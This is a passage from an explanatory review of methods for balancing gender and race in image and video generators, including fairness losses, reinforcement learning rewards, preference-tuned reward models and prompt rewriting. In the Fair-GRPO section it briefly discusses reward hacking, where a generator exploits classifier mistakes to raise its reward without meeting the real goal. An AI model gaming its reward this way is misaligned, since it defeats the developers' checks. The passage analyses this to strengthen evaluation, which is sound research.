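Liu and colleagues worked mainly on VILA-U, a unified model whose language model produces both text and image tokens. They first looked for the source of its skew. The component that encodes images kept men and women clearly distinguishable, so it probably wasn't the cause. The language model's image tokens for a neutral prompt, however, most resembled its tokens for a prompt that named the majority group. They therefore tuned the language model, in three steps:

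1. They made balanced data. Another generator, FLUX.1-dev, drew people in various occupations from prompts that named a group: male, female, white, Black, Asian or Indian. Liu and colleagues then attached these images to neutral prompts, such as "a photo of an individual in the nursing profession". This gave 10,000 examples with six images each.
2. They used supervised tuning, which raises the probability of these images given the neutral prompt.
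3. They added the balanced preference loss, which penalises any difference between the odds of two images from different groups.

The odds of an image are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability given the prompt. If OR is the odds of the man's image divided by the odds of the woman's, the loss is

*L*<sub>bal</sub> = log[1 + (σ(log OR) − ½)²]

When the odds are equal, OR is 1, σ(log OR) is ½ and the loss is zero. If the man's image has nine times the odds, σ(log OR) is 0.9 and the loss is log 1.16, or about 0.15. The loss is the same if the woman's image has nine times the odds. For the four racial groups, the method compares each group with the next in a circle and adds the four losses.

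Equal odds for paired images don't guarantee equal group frequencies. Suppose a model can draw only ten pictures of doctors, nine of men and one of a woman, each with a probability of 10%. Every pair of a man and a woman has equal odds, so the loss is zero, but women still make up 10% of the output. This happens because the loss compares individual pictures, while a group's frequency is the sum of the probabilities of all its pictures. The training pairs also came from FLUX.1-dev, so VILA-U could learn to give those pictures equal odds and still draw mostly men when it generates its own.

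Supervised tuning doesn't have this weakness, because the model imitates the proportions of the balanced data. The results suggest that most of the improvement came from this imitation. Liu and colleagues tested each version on 50 occupations, with 160 images per occupation. Each column of the table gives the average gap between group frequencies when they tuned or prompted for that column's attribute.

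| Version of VILA-U | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Prompt that asks for diversity | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Supervised tuning on balanced images | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Supervised tuning plus balanced preference loss | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The new loss reduced the gender gap and the combined gap by 0.02 each but increased the race gap by 0.03. Liu and colleagues report no margins of error for these figures, and differences this small could come from chance in training. A gap of 0.25 still means a split of about 62/38.

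Balancing one attribute did little to balance the other. After tuning for gender with the new loss, the race gap was 0.50, the highest possible value for four groups, so nearly all the images for each occupation must have shown people of the same apparent race. The reported race gap after supervised tuning for gender was 0.51, which is above that maximum, so the figure must be slightly wrong.

A model's text answers are a poor guide to the gender skew in its images, so a developer who checks only the text could miss a severe skew. Liu and colleagues gave several unified models a blank image and asked for the gender of people in various occupations, with "unknown" as one of the options. Janus often answered "unknown", yet its images had a gender gap of 0.87. They also trained VILA-U to describe the balanced images instead of generating them, and the gender gap in its own images fell only from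 0.89 to 0.83.

### Rewarding the rarer group

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example pictures, because the model generates images itself and a program scores them. Fair-GRPO, from Chen and colleagues, generates a batch for each prompt and counts the groups. If *N*<sub>*k*</sub> of the *N* images show group *k*, each of those images earns

*r*<sub>*k*</sub> = ln((*N* − *N*<sub>*k*</sub>)/*N*<sub>*k*</sub>)

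In a batch of eight images of men and two of women, each image of a man receives a reward of ln(2/8), or −1.39, and each image of a woman receives ln(8/2), or +1.39. With five of each, every reward is zero, and if women become the majority, the signs reverse. For attributes with more than two categories, the method subtracts the average reward across categories so that an even split still gives zero. It limits each reward to between −5 and +5, then adds the rewards for gender, age and race. Training makes an image more probable if its total reward exceeds the recent average for that prompt. The objective also includes a KL penalty.

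Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 10,000 neutral prompts, with 20 images per batch. Scores on their HoloFair index, where 1 is perfect diversity, rose from 0.52 to 0.68 for 3.5 Medium and from 0.66 to 0.79 for 1.5. On neutral prompts, 3.5 Medium's gain came from race (0.81 to 0.89) and age (0.50 to 0.62), since gender was already almost even.

Loaded words gave mixed results for gender. From the reported scores, we can work out how often the rarer gender appeared in the newer model's images:

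| Word in the prompt | Before Fair-GRPO | After Fair-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.5% | 9% |
| Intelligent | 2.5% | 9% |
| Professional | 27% | 21% |
| Successful | 8% | 5.5% |

So the average improved while two of the stereotypes that matter most in discussions of work became slightly stronger.

Any method that optimises a classifier's output risks reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without getting closer to the real goal, for example by drawing faces that the classifier mislabels. Chen and colleagues conclude that Fair-GRPO avoided this because the index on separate test prompts rose along with the training reward. But the same classifiers supplied both the reward and the index, so both would still have risen if the model had learned to exploit the classifiers' mistakes. The check is good evidence that the gains carry over to new prompts, but not that they would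 hold with a different classifier.

### Crediting what each image adds

Onoda and colleagues used several classifiers to test their own method, multi-axis Max@K. To train a model with their score for how many groups a set covers, they had to divide that score among the images. In the simplest version, image *i* gets this credit for group *d*:

*A*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*d*</sup> = max(0, *r*<sub>*d*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − max<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> *r*<sub>*d*</sub>(*x*<sub>*j*</sub>))

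Here *r*<sub>*d*</sub>(*x*) is a score from 0 to 1 for how much a person looks like a member of group *d*. For each group, only the image with the highest score in the set gets credit, equal to its lead over the second-highest score. Suppose three images score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.30 for "white" and 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 for "Black". The first image gets 0.10 for "white". The second gets nothing, because another image scores higher for each group. The third gets 0.50 for "Black", because it is the only image in the set with a plausibly Black face.

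The model generates 16 images per prompt, and the program averages each image's credit over many smaller sets of these images. It also subtracts a baseline, so images that only repeat a group can get negative credit.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,080 neutral prompts and tested it on 200 occupations, with 16 images each. They also trained the same model with a count-based reward adapted from Fair-GRPO. The measure of balance was

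*F* = 1 − Σ<sub>*d*</sub> |*p*<sub>*d*</sub> − 1/*D*| / [2(1 − 1/*D*)]

where *p*<sub>*d*</sub> is the frequency of group *d* across all prompts and *D* is the number of groups. *F* is 1 for equal frequencies and 0 if only one group appears. The table gives *F* for five racial groups, averaged over three training runs for the tuned models.

| Model | CLIP, which also supplied the reward | Vision-language model | FairFace classifier |
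|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Count-based reward | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Multi-axis Max@K | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The gains were at least as large under the two evaluators not used in training, which is much better evidence against reward hacking. The evaluators often disagreed about individual faces, especially Indian and Latino ones. But when Onoda and colleagues counted only images on which all three evaluators agreed, training still raised *F* from 0.28 to 0.70.

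When they varied the set size *k*, all three scores rose as *k* grew from 1 to 5. Beyond 5, only the CLIP score kept rising, so further gains in reward no longer made the images more balanced by other measures. They therefore set *k* to the number of groups.

The count-based reward did worse. Training for gender alone, which was already fairly balanced, widened the FairFace split from about 59/41 to 70/30. Rewarding the rarer group can therefore increase the imbalance. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' results, because the two teams used different classifiers, training prompts and tests.

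One reason for the weaker results may be that no image can get the reward for a group unless that group appears in the batch. The original model drew Black people in 3.4% of its occupation images. If that frequency applied to every prompt, 57% of batches of 16 would contain no Black people. With Max@K, the image with the highest score for "Black" can still get some credit, even if the classifier's top label is another group. Onoda and colleagues also blamed the count's reliance on one label per face, but replacing the labels with probabilities didn't help, so that can't be the whole explanation.

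### Balance that disappears within a prompt

*F* pools the images from all 200 occupations, which can hide skews within individual occupations. After Max@K training, one run produced 27% white, 8% Black, 19% Asian, 14% Indian and 31% Latino people. If every occupation had this mix, about 65% of the 16-image batches would contain all five groups. Only 19% did, up from 9% before training. Many occupations must therefore still lean heavily toward particular groups, and the overall balance comes partly from averaging across occupations.

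Balance learned on one kind of prompt may not carry over to another. FLUX.1-dev produced 91% women on the neutral prompts used for training and 65% men on the occupation prompts used for testing. Max@K training increased variety on the neutral prompts by producing more men, but left the occupation prompts at 65% men. The count-based reward raised that share to 71%. Max@K moved the test occupations toward balance, to about 60/40, only when Onoda and colleagues trained the model on other occupations.

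This failure suggests that the model learned to draw more men rather than to balance groups in general. Real users' prompts are skewed in both directions, so a developer would need training prompts that are too.

The gain in *F* also depends on how the prompt is worded. Max@K raised *F* from 0.49 to 0.77 on the standard test prompts, but only from 0.46 to 0.57 on prompts for "a portrait of" someone in the same occupations, as measured with the FairFace classifier.

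### What happens to image quality

Generating more images of women doesn't require lowering image quality, but tuning or steering the model might lower it as a side effect. The table shows the change in two kinds of score relative to each study's original model. CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Method and model | Balanced attribute | Match with prompt (CLIP) | Another quality score |
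|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced preference loss, VILA-U (Liu and colleagues) | Gender | −1.8% | Visual quality −8% |
| Balanced preference loss, VILA-U (Liu and colleagues) | Race | −2.1% | Visual quality −4% |
| Fair-GRPO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (Chen and colleagues) | Gender, age and race | +1.3% | Aesthetic score −0.6% |
| Multi-axis Max@K, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (Onoda and colleagues) | Race | +1.4% | Aesthetic score +2.6% |
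| Text-embedding steering, Stable Diffusion 2.1 (Kim and colleagues) | Gender | +0.6% | Inception score +10% |
| Text-embedding steering, Stable Diffusion 2.1 (Kim and colleagues) | Race | −1.4% | Inception score +11% |

The measured losses in image quality are small, and the reinforcement learning methods show almost none. The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and test prompts differ. In the text of their paper, Chen and colleagues report a larger gain in prompt match than the table above shows, but they calculate it from a baseline of 0.2122, which their tables list as the original model's score on a different measure.

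Some quality scores also depend on balance itself. The Inception score rises with the variety of images as well as their clarity, so it may improve just because a model draws more kinds of people. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real photographs. Chen and colleagues report that Fair-GRPO improved FID from 143 to 135, and Kim and colleagues report that steering for gender improved it from 259 to 226. But both teams compared the images with photographs drawn largely or entirely from FairFace's balanced collection. A model could therefore improve its FID by matching the photographs' mix of people, even if no single picture became more realistic.

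Kim and colleagues also measure how similar each image is to the one the original model would have made. Turning a male CEO into a female one should lower this similarity, so a lower score can mean that the method worked.

A fair comparison has to consider balance and quality together. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The methods that no other method dominates form the Pareto frontier, where improving on one goal means giving up some of the other. In Liu and colleagues' gender results, two versions of VILA-U are on the frontier for balance and prompt match. Asking for diversity in the prompt gave a gap of 0.56 and a CLIP score of 28.5, higher than the original model's 28.2. The balanced preference loss gave a gap of 0.25 and a CLIP score of 27.7. For race, supervised tuning alone dominates the version with the balanced preference loss on these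 two measures, although the version with the loss has a better Inception score.

Onoda and colleagues tested several methods on one model. For race, Max@K balanced the groups best and also scored highest on prompt match, aesthetics and predicted human preference. Two methods that intervene during generation, FairImagen and Weak Guidance, lowered the prompt-match score by about 30%. That figure probably overstates their usual loss, because the team chose the settings that gave each method its best balance. Milder settings might preserve more quality, but none of those tested matched Max@K's balance.

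The method used to balance a model can affect image quality more than the degree of balance achieved. Chen and colleagues also tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium directly on their collection of face images. The HoloFair index rose to 0.62, a smaller gain than with Fair-GRPO, yet the aesthetic score fell by 8% and the prompt match by 4%. The KL penalty is not always what protects quality, since Max@K without it gave slightly better balance and almost identical quality scores.

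Averages can hide damage to one group's images, so Kim and colleagues compare how well images match their prompts across groups. Steering reduced the difference between racial groups from 2.06 to 0.86 points. But when they applied only the first, early adjustment for gender, the difference between men and women grew from 1.06 to 5.76 points, even though the average match improved.

Tuning could also affect pictures that have nothing to do with people, so Onoda and colleagues tested Max@K on 80 prompts for objects, animals, food and empty scenes. Max@K didn't add people to these pictures, and the quality scores stayed the same or rose slightly. All the Max@K results come from automatic scores, but Li and colleagues used human evaluators for PopAlign and found no notable loss of quality.

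The methods differ more in computing time than in quality scores. Max@K took 19 to 23 GPU-hours of training per run and then generates images at the original speed. Text-embedding steering needs no training but adds 34 seconds to every image, which comes to about 20 GPU-hours after 2,100 images. This comparison is approximate because the two teams used different models and chips.

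## What does tuning on human preferences do to group frequencies?

Developers usually tune image and video models on human preferences to get better-looking output that fits the prompt. This tuning can also greatly change the mix of people in the output, even though developers aren't aiming for any particular mix. In one experiment, tuning a video model on one reward model raised the share of men from 90% to 96%, while tuning it on two others lowered the share to 61% and 69%.

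These figures come from *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which traces people's choices between images from the datasets that record them to the reward models trained on those datasets, and then to the video models tuned on the rewards.

### From recorded choices to tuned video models

Their test, VideoBiasEval, uses prompts for 42 everyday actions, such as baking, reading and fishing. Some prompts mention only "a person", and others name one of seven ethnic groups. They generated ten videos per prompt. Three vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, then labelled the person's apparent gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video, and majority votes decided the final labels. When three people checked 400 videos, their majority view matched the automatic label 99% of the time for gender and 83% for ethnicity.

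Preference tuning starts with datasets such as HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, in which people chose between images made for the same prompt. Cai and colleagues looked at pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. In HPDv2, people chose the man more often for 18 of 26 actions. In Pick-a-Pic, they chose the woman more often for 11 of 18. If each action were equally likely to favor the man or the woman, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPDv2 and about half the time for Pick-a-Pic. The counts are therefore only weak evidence of what the raters preferred.

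White people were also the largest ethnic group in both datasets, at 43% in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. Cai and colleagues interpret this as a preference for white people, but the percentages alone don't show this, because white people may have been just as common in the rejected images.

To test the reward models, Cai and colleagues used the image generator FLUX to make 100 pictures for each combination of action, ethnic group and gender. Each reward model then scored the pictures against a prompt that left out the gender. They also tuned the same video model separately on each reward model. The table gives the average score for men minus the average score for women, in standard deviations. It also gives the share of men in videos made from prompts that named an ethnic group but no gender.

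| Reward model used for tuning | Trained on | Score gap, men minus women | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original video model) | – | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | HPDv2 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | Unreleased dataset | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic | −0.12 | 69% |
| Altered data, man always wins | Pairs made for the test | +1.53 | 98% |
| Altered data, woman always wins | Pairs made for the test | −0.74 | 65% |

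The last two rows show results from a test of whether developers can control the shift. Cai and colleagues made 2.94 million pairs by matching every picture of a man with every picture of a woman from the same action and ethnic group. They trained two reward models on these pairs, one with the man always labeled as preferred and the other with the woman, and added some ordinary HPDv2 pairs to both. Each reward model moved the video model in the intended direction. They did not train a neutral reward model because they expected it to leave the original male skew uncorrected, which also follows from the exponential reward formula.

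In all five cases, the video model moved toward the gender that the reward model scored higher, but the size of the gap in scores predicted the size of the shift poorly. HPSv2.1 had a gap of only −0.10, not significantly different from that of CLIP, the model its developers started from. Yet tuning on HPSv2.1 reduced the share of men more than tuning on the reward model trained to always prefer women, which had a gap of −0.74. A developer who checked HPSv2.1's gap before tuning would probably have expected little change. The gaps were measured on FLUX's pictures, so they may not reflect how the reward models score frames from the video model.

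The average gap can also be near zero because opposite preferences cancel out. PickScore favoured men by 0.15 among Indian people and women by 0.35 among Latino people. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found similar cancellation in reward models for text.

Even the direction of the change can be hard to predict from the reward model alone. Cai and colleagues also compared two existing tuned video models with their untuned versions. The share of men rose from 88% to 92% in T2V-Turbo-V1, whose developers used HPSv2.1 and two models that compare videos with text. When Cai and colleagues used HPSv2.1 as the reward for a closely related model, the share of men fell sharply. The two additional rewards may explain the difference, but the comparison can't separate their effects. In InstructVideo, tuned on HPSv2.0, the share of men rose from 74% to 76%,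 which could be due to chance.

### Ethnicity and stability within a video

The effects on ethnicity were less clear. With prompts that named no ethnic group, 89% of the people in the original model's videos were white. After tuning, the figure was 87% with HPSv2.0, 93% with HPSv2.1 and 88% with PickScore. Each percentage comes from 420 videos, so these differences are weak evidence of a change.

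After tuning on HPSv2.0, the model generated only white and Middle Eastern people, while Black and East Asian people, who had been about 1% and 2% of the original output, disappeared. This produced what looks like a much bigger improvement in the paper's score for over-representation of white people, which fell from 0.64 to 0.37. The score subtracts an equal share from the actual share, and the published numbers imply that the equal share counts only groups that appeared at least once. The equal share was therefore 25% for the original model, which generated four groups, and 50% after tuning, when only two remained. Black and East Asian people also disappeared with HPSv2.1, but not with PickScore.

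Tuning also made people's appearance more stable within each video. The share of videos in which all 16 sampled frames received the same gender label rose from 88.5% with the original model to 98.3% after tuning with HPSv2.0. For ethnicity, the share rose from 57% to 83% with HPSv2.1. This stability doesn't itself change how often each group appears. It improves quality, since a person shouldn't change ethnicity halfway through a clip, but Cai and colleagues worry that it also makes stereotyped portrayals smoother and more convincing, so viewers are less likely to notice that something is wrong.

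### Still images and attractive faces

Studies of still images suggest one way that tuning could change the gender mix even if raters have no view about gender. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, telling them that all the faces were AI-generated although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people gave higher ranks to faces they found attractive, even when asked to judge image fidelity. The effect was larger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings.

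Reward models had the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues used an editing program to vary 40 facial attributes one at a time. Of these edits, making a face more attractive correlated most strongly with the scores from PickScore, HPSv2.1 and two other reward models. The correlation was 0.64 for PickScore and 0.68 for HPSv2.1, but only 0.30 for ImageReward, whose instructions to raters emphasized personal taste less. The edits may have changed other features too, but HPSv3, a later model, also gave higher scores to attractive faces in unedited photographs.

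When Mannering and colleagues tuned a face generator on PickScore, the faces became younger and more female, and non-white faces often became white. They also optimised 300 images for HPSv2.1 by adjusting the starting noise while leaving the generator unchanged. Apparent gender changed from male to female in 61 images and from female to male in three. All the faces looked white before and after, so this test could not reveal a shift in race.

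A preference for attractive faces may therefore help explain why PickScore and HPSv2.1 reduced the share of men in Cai and colleagues' videos, though nobody has tested this directly. If so, a model can move closer to gender balance for a reason unrelated to fairness, while the people it shows span a narrower range of ages.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, found that other rewards shifted images toward men. They also started with images of people from particular groups and optimised the starting noise using neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor". Optimising for ImageReward made more than 39% of the women appear male.

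The racial shifts were larger. On average, the classifier labelled 89.2% of initially non-white people as white after optimisation for HPS, and 76.1% after optimisation for ImageReward. Abdel Magid and colleagues had searched for the noise that produced these starting images, so even a neutral disturbance might have returned the images to the generator's usual output. But when they minimised the reward instead, non-white people kept their apparent race more often, which suggests that the reward was at least partly responsible.

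The evidence about racial preferences conflicts. In Cai and colleagues' test, HPSv2.0 gave white people the lowest average score of the seven groups. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest. The first test used scenes of everyday actions, while the second used faces and people in occupational settings, so the reward may depend heavily on the type of picture. Neither result shows how often a still-image generator would depict each group after tuning. Optimising one image's noise can reveal what a reward favours, but it doesn't change the generator.

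In Abdel Magid and colleagues' tests, reward models tended to score men higher in jobs that mostly men do and women higher in jobs that mostly women do. Tuning an image generator on such a reward could make it show more engineers as men and more nurses as women, with little change in the overall gender mix. The pattern wasn't symmetrical, since the models also scored men higher in a substantial number of occupations where most workers are women.

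Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Group frequencies don't measure this effect, so a model could show equal numbers of men and women and still sexualise women more often.

### Why small reward gaps have large effects

Even a slight preference can shift the mix sharply when the KL penalty is weak, as in the earlier example of a model that starts at 90% men. Tuning multiplies the odds that an image shows a man by a factor that depends exponentially on 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. Halving β therefore squares this factor, so 2.4 becomes 5.8.

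Tuning can also reduce variety when raters don't care about gender at all. Imagine a reward of 1 for every acceptable picture and 0 for every unacceptable one. The usual tuning objective then becomes

μ − β KL(*p* ‖ *p*<sub>0</sub>)

where μ is the share of acceptable pictures. Suppose training could produce either of these models:

| Model | Acceptable pictures (μ) | KL divergence | Objective with β = 0.1 | Objective with β = 0.001 |
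|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 98% | 1 | 0.88 | 0.979 |
| Narrow | 100% | 6 | 0.40 | 0.994 |

The divergence would be 6 if the narrow model always drew one kind of picture that made up about one in 400 of the original outputs. With the stronger penalty, the varied model scores much higher. When β is below 0.004, the narrow model scores higher because its extra two percentage points of acceptable pictures outweigh the penalty for its loss of variety.

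*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument for models that generate a sequence of tokens. In principle, the best result would be a model that produces only acceptable outputs, in their original proportions. A real model may be unable to represent that distribution, but it can easily learn to repeat one acceptable output, so training tends toward repetition when β is small.

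Suppose that the narrow model produces only one kind of picture for each prompt, that this kind shows a single gender, and that the rewards are unrelated to gender. If 90% of the original pictures for a prompt showed men, there is about a 90% chance that the tuned model will show only men for that prompt. Over many prompts that start with this split, women would still make up about 10% of the images, but each prompt would produce only men or only women. Before tuning, a batch of 20 images for one of these prompts would have included at least one woman 88% of the time. An audit that pooled all the prompts would miss this change.

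Experiments confirm that preference tuning can reduce overall variety. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium on PickScore and HPSv2. Diversity fell, and a KL penalty only partly prevented the loss. Tuning with the paper's method, DRIFT, which adds a reward for variety within each group of generated images, reduced diversity much less. The probability-scaled rewards in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* prevent collapse without a KL penalty, so the penalty's weight, β, only sets a compromise between matching the original model and generating outputs in proportion to their rewards.

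But these measures of diversity usually don't count demographic groups. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025), for example, measures the average visual difference between pairs of images. This average can fall because poses and backgrounds become more alike, even if the mix of people stays the same. The disappearance of some groups from Cai and colleagues' videos is more direct evidence of demographic narrowing, although those groups were already rare.

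### When a community states its values

All these reward models learned from general ratings of image quality and fit to the prompt. For LIVS, Mushkani and colleagues instead used six criteria that community members in Montreal chose for public spaces: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. They tuned SDXL with DPO on 35,510 annotations from 18 people.

In the evaluation, about 700 judgements favoured the tuned model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100, or about half, favoured neither. Comfort and invitingness, which had the most annotations in the training data, improved more than other criteria. Inclusivity and diversity received more neutral ratings.

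A neutral rating could mean that two images were equally good, that the annotator couldn't see a relevant difference, or that tuning had changed too little. Prompts written by people produced fewer neutral ratings than prompts written by a language model, so the neutral ratings were partly due to the test prompts. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) argues that cities should treat such neutrality as a sign that an issue needs discussion, rather than force it into a training objective. That seems more reasonable when people disagree about values than when they can't see a difference.

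### What one label leaves out

Annotators gave more information than DPO could use. For each pair of images, they saw three of the six criteria, chosen at random, and moved a slider for one or more of them to show which image was better and by how much. Mushkani and colleagues reduced these ratings to a single winner per pair by majority vote across criteria, and did not use the neutral labels in training.

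Suppose an annotator slightly prefers image A for safety and comfort but strongly prefers image B for diversity. A wins the vote two to one. DPO then trains the model to make A more likely relative to B, which also reinforces whatever made A worse for diversity. The training label omits the disagreement and the strength of each preference, although the dataset records both.

The label can also depend on which criteria the annotator sees. If A is better on three of the six criteria and B is better on the other three, A wins for half of the possible selections of three criteria. If A is better on four, it wins for 80% of them. A serious accessibility problem might affect the label only when the annotator sees that criterion, and even then the option with the problem could win on the other two.

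Sometimes no ranking fits the votes. Imagine three images that annotators compare on the same three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A | B | C |
| Comfort | B | C | A |
| Diversity | C | A | B |

A beats B on safety and diversity, B beats C on safety and comfort, and C beats A on comfort and diversity. Each comparison has a clear winner, but no fixed scores can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. DPO assumes that such scores exist, so it has to average the conflicting preferences, which hides the conflict.

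The tuned model also combines the labels of people with different needs. People with mobility difficulties typically gave images lower scores for accessibility or safety. If one person rejects a plaza because of its steps and several others choose it because it looks inviting, the labels used for DPO show only that more people chose the plaza than rejected it. No single demographic characteristic explained people's preferences in the evaluation, so averaging within each group wouldn't completely solve the problem. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that the text reward models it tested consistently matched the opinions of some demographic groups better than others.

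"Diversity" was one of the criteria, so this community's preferences included a varied mix of people. But the criterion appeared in only about half of the comparisons, and when annotators rated all three criteria they saw, it accounted for one vote in three. It also applied to single scenes, so a model could satisfy it by drawing a varied crowd in every plaza and still draw a man almost every time someone asks for "a doctor".

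### Two ways to respect disagreement

Pluralistic alignment means designing a model to serve people with different values instead of following one averaged preference. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* distinguishes several versions of this goal. In steerable pluralism, the model faithfully follows a particular perspective chosen by a user or developer. In distributional pluralism, it matches the spread of a population's answers, as in the earlier 55/45 example. In Overton pluralism, it presents all reasonable answers, which for images might mean showing a varied set at once.

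Suppose that 70% of users want a picture of a male doctor and 30% want a female one. A steerable model could let each user choose, so everyone would get the gender they wanted. A distributional model would draw a man 70% of the time for every user. The group frequencies would be 70/30 in both cases, but with the distributional model only 58% of users would get the gender they wanted.

A distributional model matches the distribution of a population's answers, not its demographic make-up. If half the population were women but 70% of people wanted pictures of male doctors, the target would be 70% men. A steerable model doesn't guarantee equal group frequencies either, because it follows a request for an all-male set.

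Mushkani and colleagues connect LIVS with both Overton and distributional pluralism because it collects many local views. This describes the dataset better than the tuned model, which was trained on one label per pair and has no information about whose priorities to follow. Mushkani and colleagues suggest adding personalised layers to a shared image model so it could adapt to different groups. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism. A steerable image model also needs information about whether the user wants a particular person in one image or a particular mix of people across many.

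## Can users set the demographic mix themselves?

The simplest way to find out what mix of people a user wants is to ask. The user can then declare a target, such as 50% women among pictures of doctors. This leaves the choice to the user, as in preference alignment, but sets a standard for frequencies across many images, as in group balance. Some systems aim for a declared target without retraining the image generator, either by changing the prompts or by choosing among finished images.

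### Splitting one prompt into several

Nizam and Davis call their method target-based prompting. For a prompt such as "a doctor", it works like this:

1. The user picks a scope, such as American or worldwide statistics, or asks for equal shares.
2. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, proposes demographic groups and their shares, cites sources and rates its confidence in the figures. In one example for doctors, the proposal was 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% "Other", with a confidence of 0.82.
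3. The language model writes a version of the prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian".
4. The system divides the images among these prompts in proportion to the target. With the shares above, about 28 of 50 images would come from the prompt for a white doctor and three from the prompt for a Black doctor.
5. The system measures skin tone in the finished images. It also saves the target, sources and confidence score in a file that others can inspect.

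The main tests gave every group that GPT-4o listed an equal share and used 50 images per prompt. All 36 prompts ran on Realistic Vision 5.1, and the 30 that named occupations also ran on three other generators. The table gives the squared error relative to an even split between light, medium and dark skin, averaged over the occupations.

| Generator | Original prompt | Target-based prompting |
|---|---|---|
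| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

An error of 0.129 corresponds to a split of roughly 63/19/18, and an error of 0.030 to roughly 47/27/26. In Realistic Vision's pictures of high-status jobs, such as judge and surgeon, the two darkest of the six skin types rose from under 2% of images to 30%. In low-status jobs, such as janitor, the darkest type fell from 34% to 18%. The six prompts without an occupation used the fallback target of equal shares for each skin type. Pictures of people suspected of a crime or with a criminal record had leaned toward dark skin, but every type came within two percentage points of its target.

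Two earlier methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, made the mix on Realistic Vision less even than no intervention, with errors of 0.378 and 0.335. Nizam and Davis think this happened because captions in training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so asking for dark skin affects the images much more than asking for light skin. Friedrich and colleagues' Fair Diffusion had an average error of 0.086. It did better than target-based prompting on moderate-status jobs but worse on the other two groups of jobs.

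Dividing the images among group-specific prompts fixes how many images the system requests for each group, but it doesn't guarantee how many will show that group. Nizam and Davis therefore go too far when they say this division ensures that the outputs meet the target, whatever the generator's own tendencies. In one of their tests, they set a target of 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% white and 5% Asian people for 50 images, which means 40 requests for Black people. The darkest skin type appeared in 43 images, so at least three of those came from requests for other groups.

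### Three weak points

The targets in these tests were equal shares, a half-and-half blend of equal shares and GPT-4o's proposed proportions, and a deliberately extreme mix. No test used GPT-4o's proportions alone. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that the proposed figures may be wrong, but they don't report how often the figures matched the cited sources. The confidence score is the language model's own estimate. Checking the images against the declared target wouldn't reveal a wrong statistic either, because images that matched a wrong target exactly would have zero error.

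Even when the shares are equal, they depend on the language model, because it chooses the groups and the number of groups determines the size of each share. It is also unclear whom a prompt for "Other" should depict, although this category made up almost a fifth of the example target.

The second weakness, as described earlier, is that the system requests racial groups but measures skin tones. This affects the table above, because equal numbers of white, Asian, Black and "Other" doctors won't necessarily split evenly into light, medium and dark skin. A system could therefore meet its declared target exactly and still score poorly.

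The generators in these tests were also all released in 2022 or 2023, and newer ones may respond differently to demographic wording. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) tests a related method on more recent generators. The method aims for equal shares of every attribute that the prompt leaves open and keeps any that the user specified, without asking for a target. Its knowledge graph, a database of statements that each link two concepts, has about 1,200 entries on stereotypes, their opposites and cultural practices. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt using the five most relevant entries, and a separate call to GPT-4o scores the new wording for bias and inclusiveness. If the score is too low or the meaning has changed too much, the process repeats, up to five times.

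The results for race were mixed. The table gives the effective number of racial groups, which is 7 if all seven categories appear equally often and 1 if only one appears.

| Generator | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 3.97 | 3.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.73 | 3.19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.55 | 3.28 |
| SD Lightning | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| Zimage | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.21 | 2.63 |
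| Qwen-VL-2512 | 1.56 | 2.82 |

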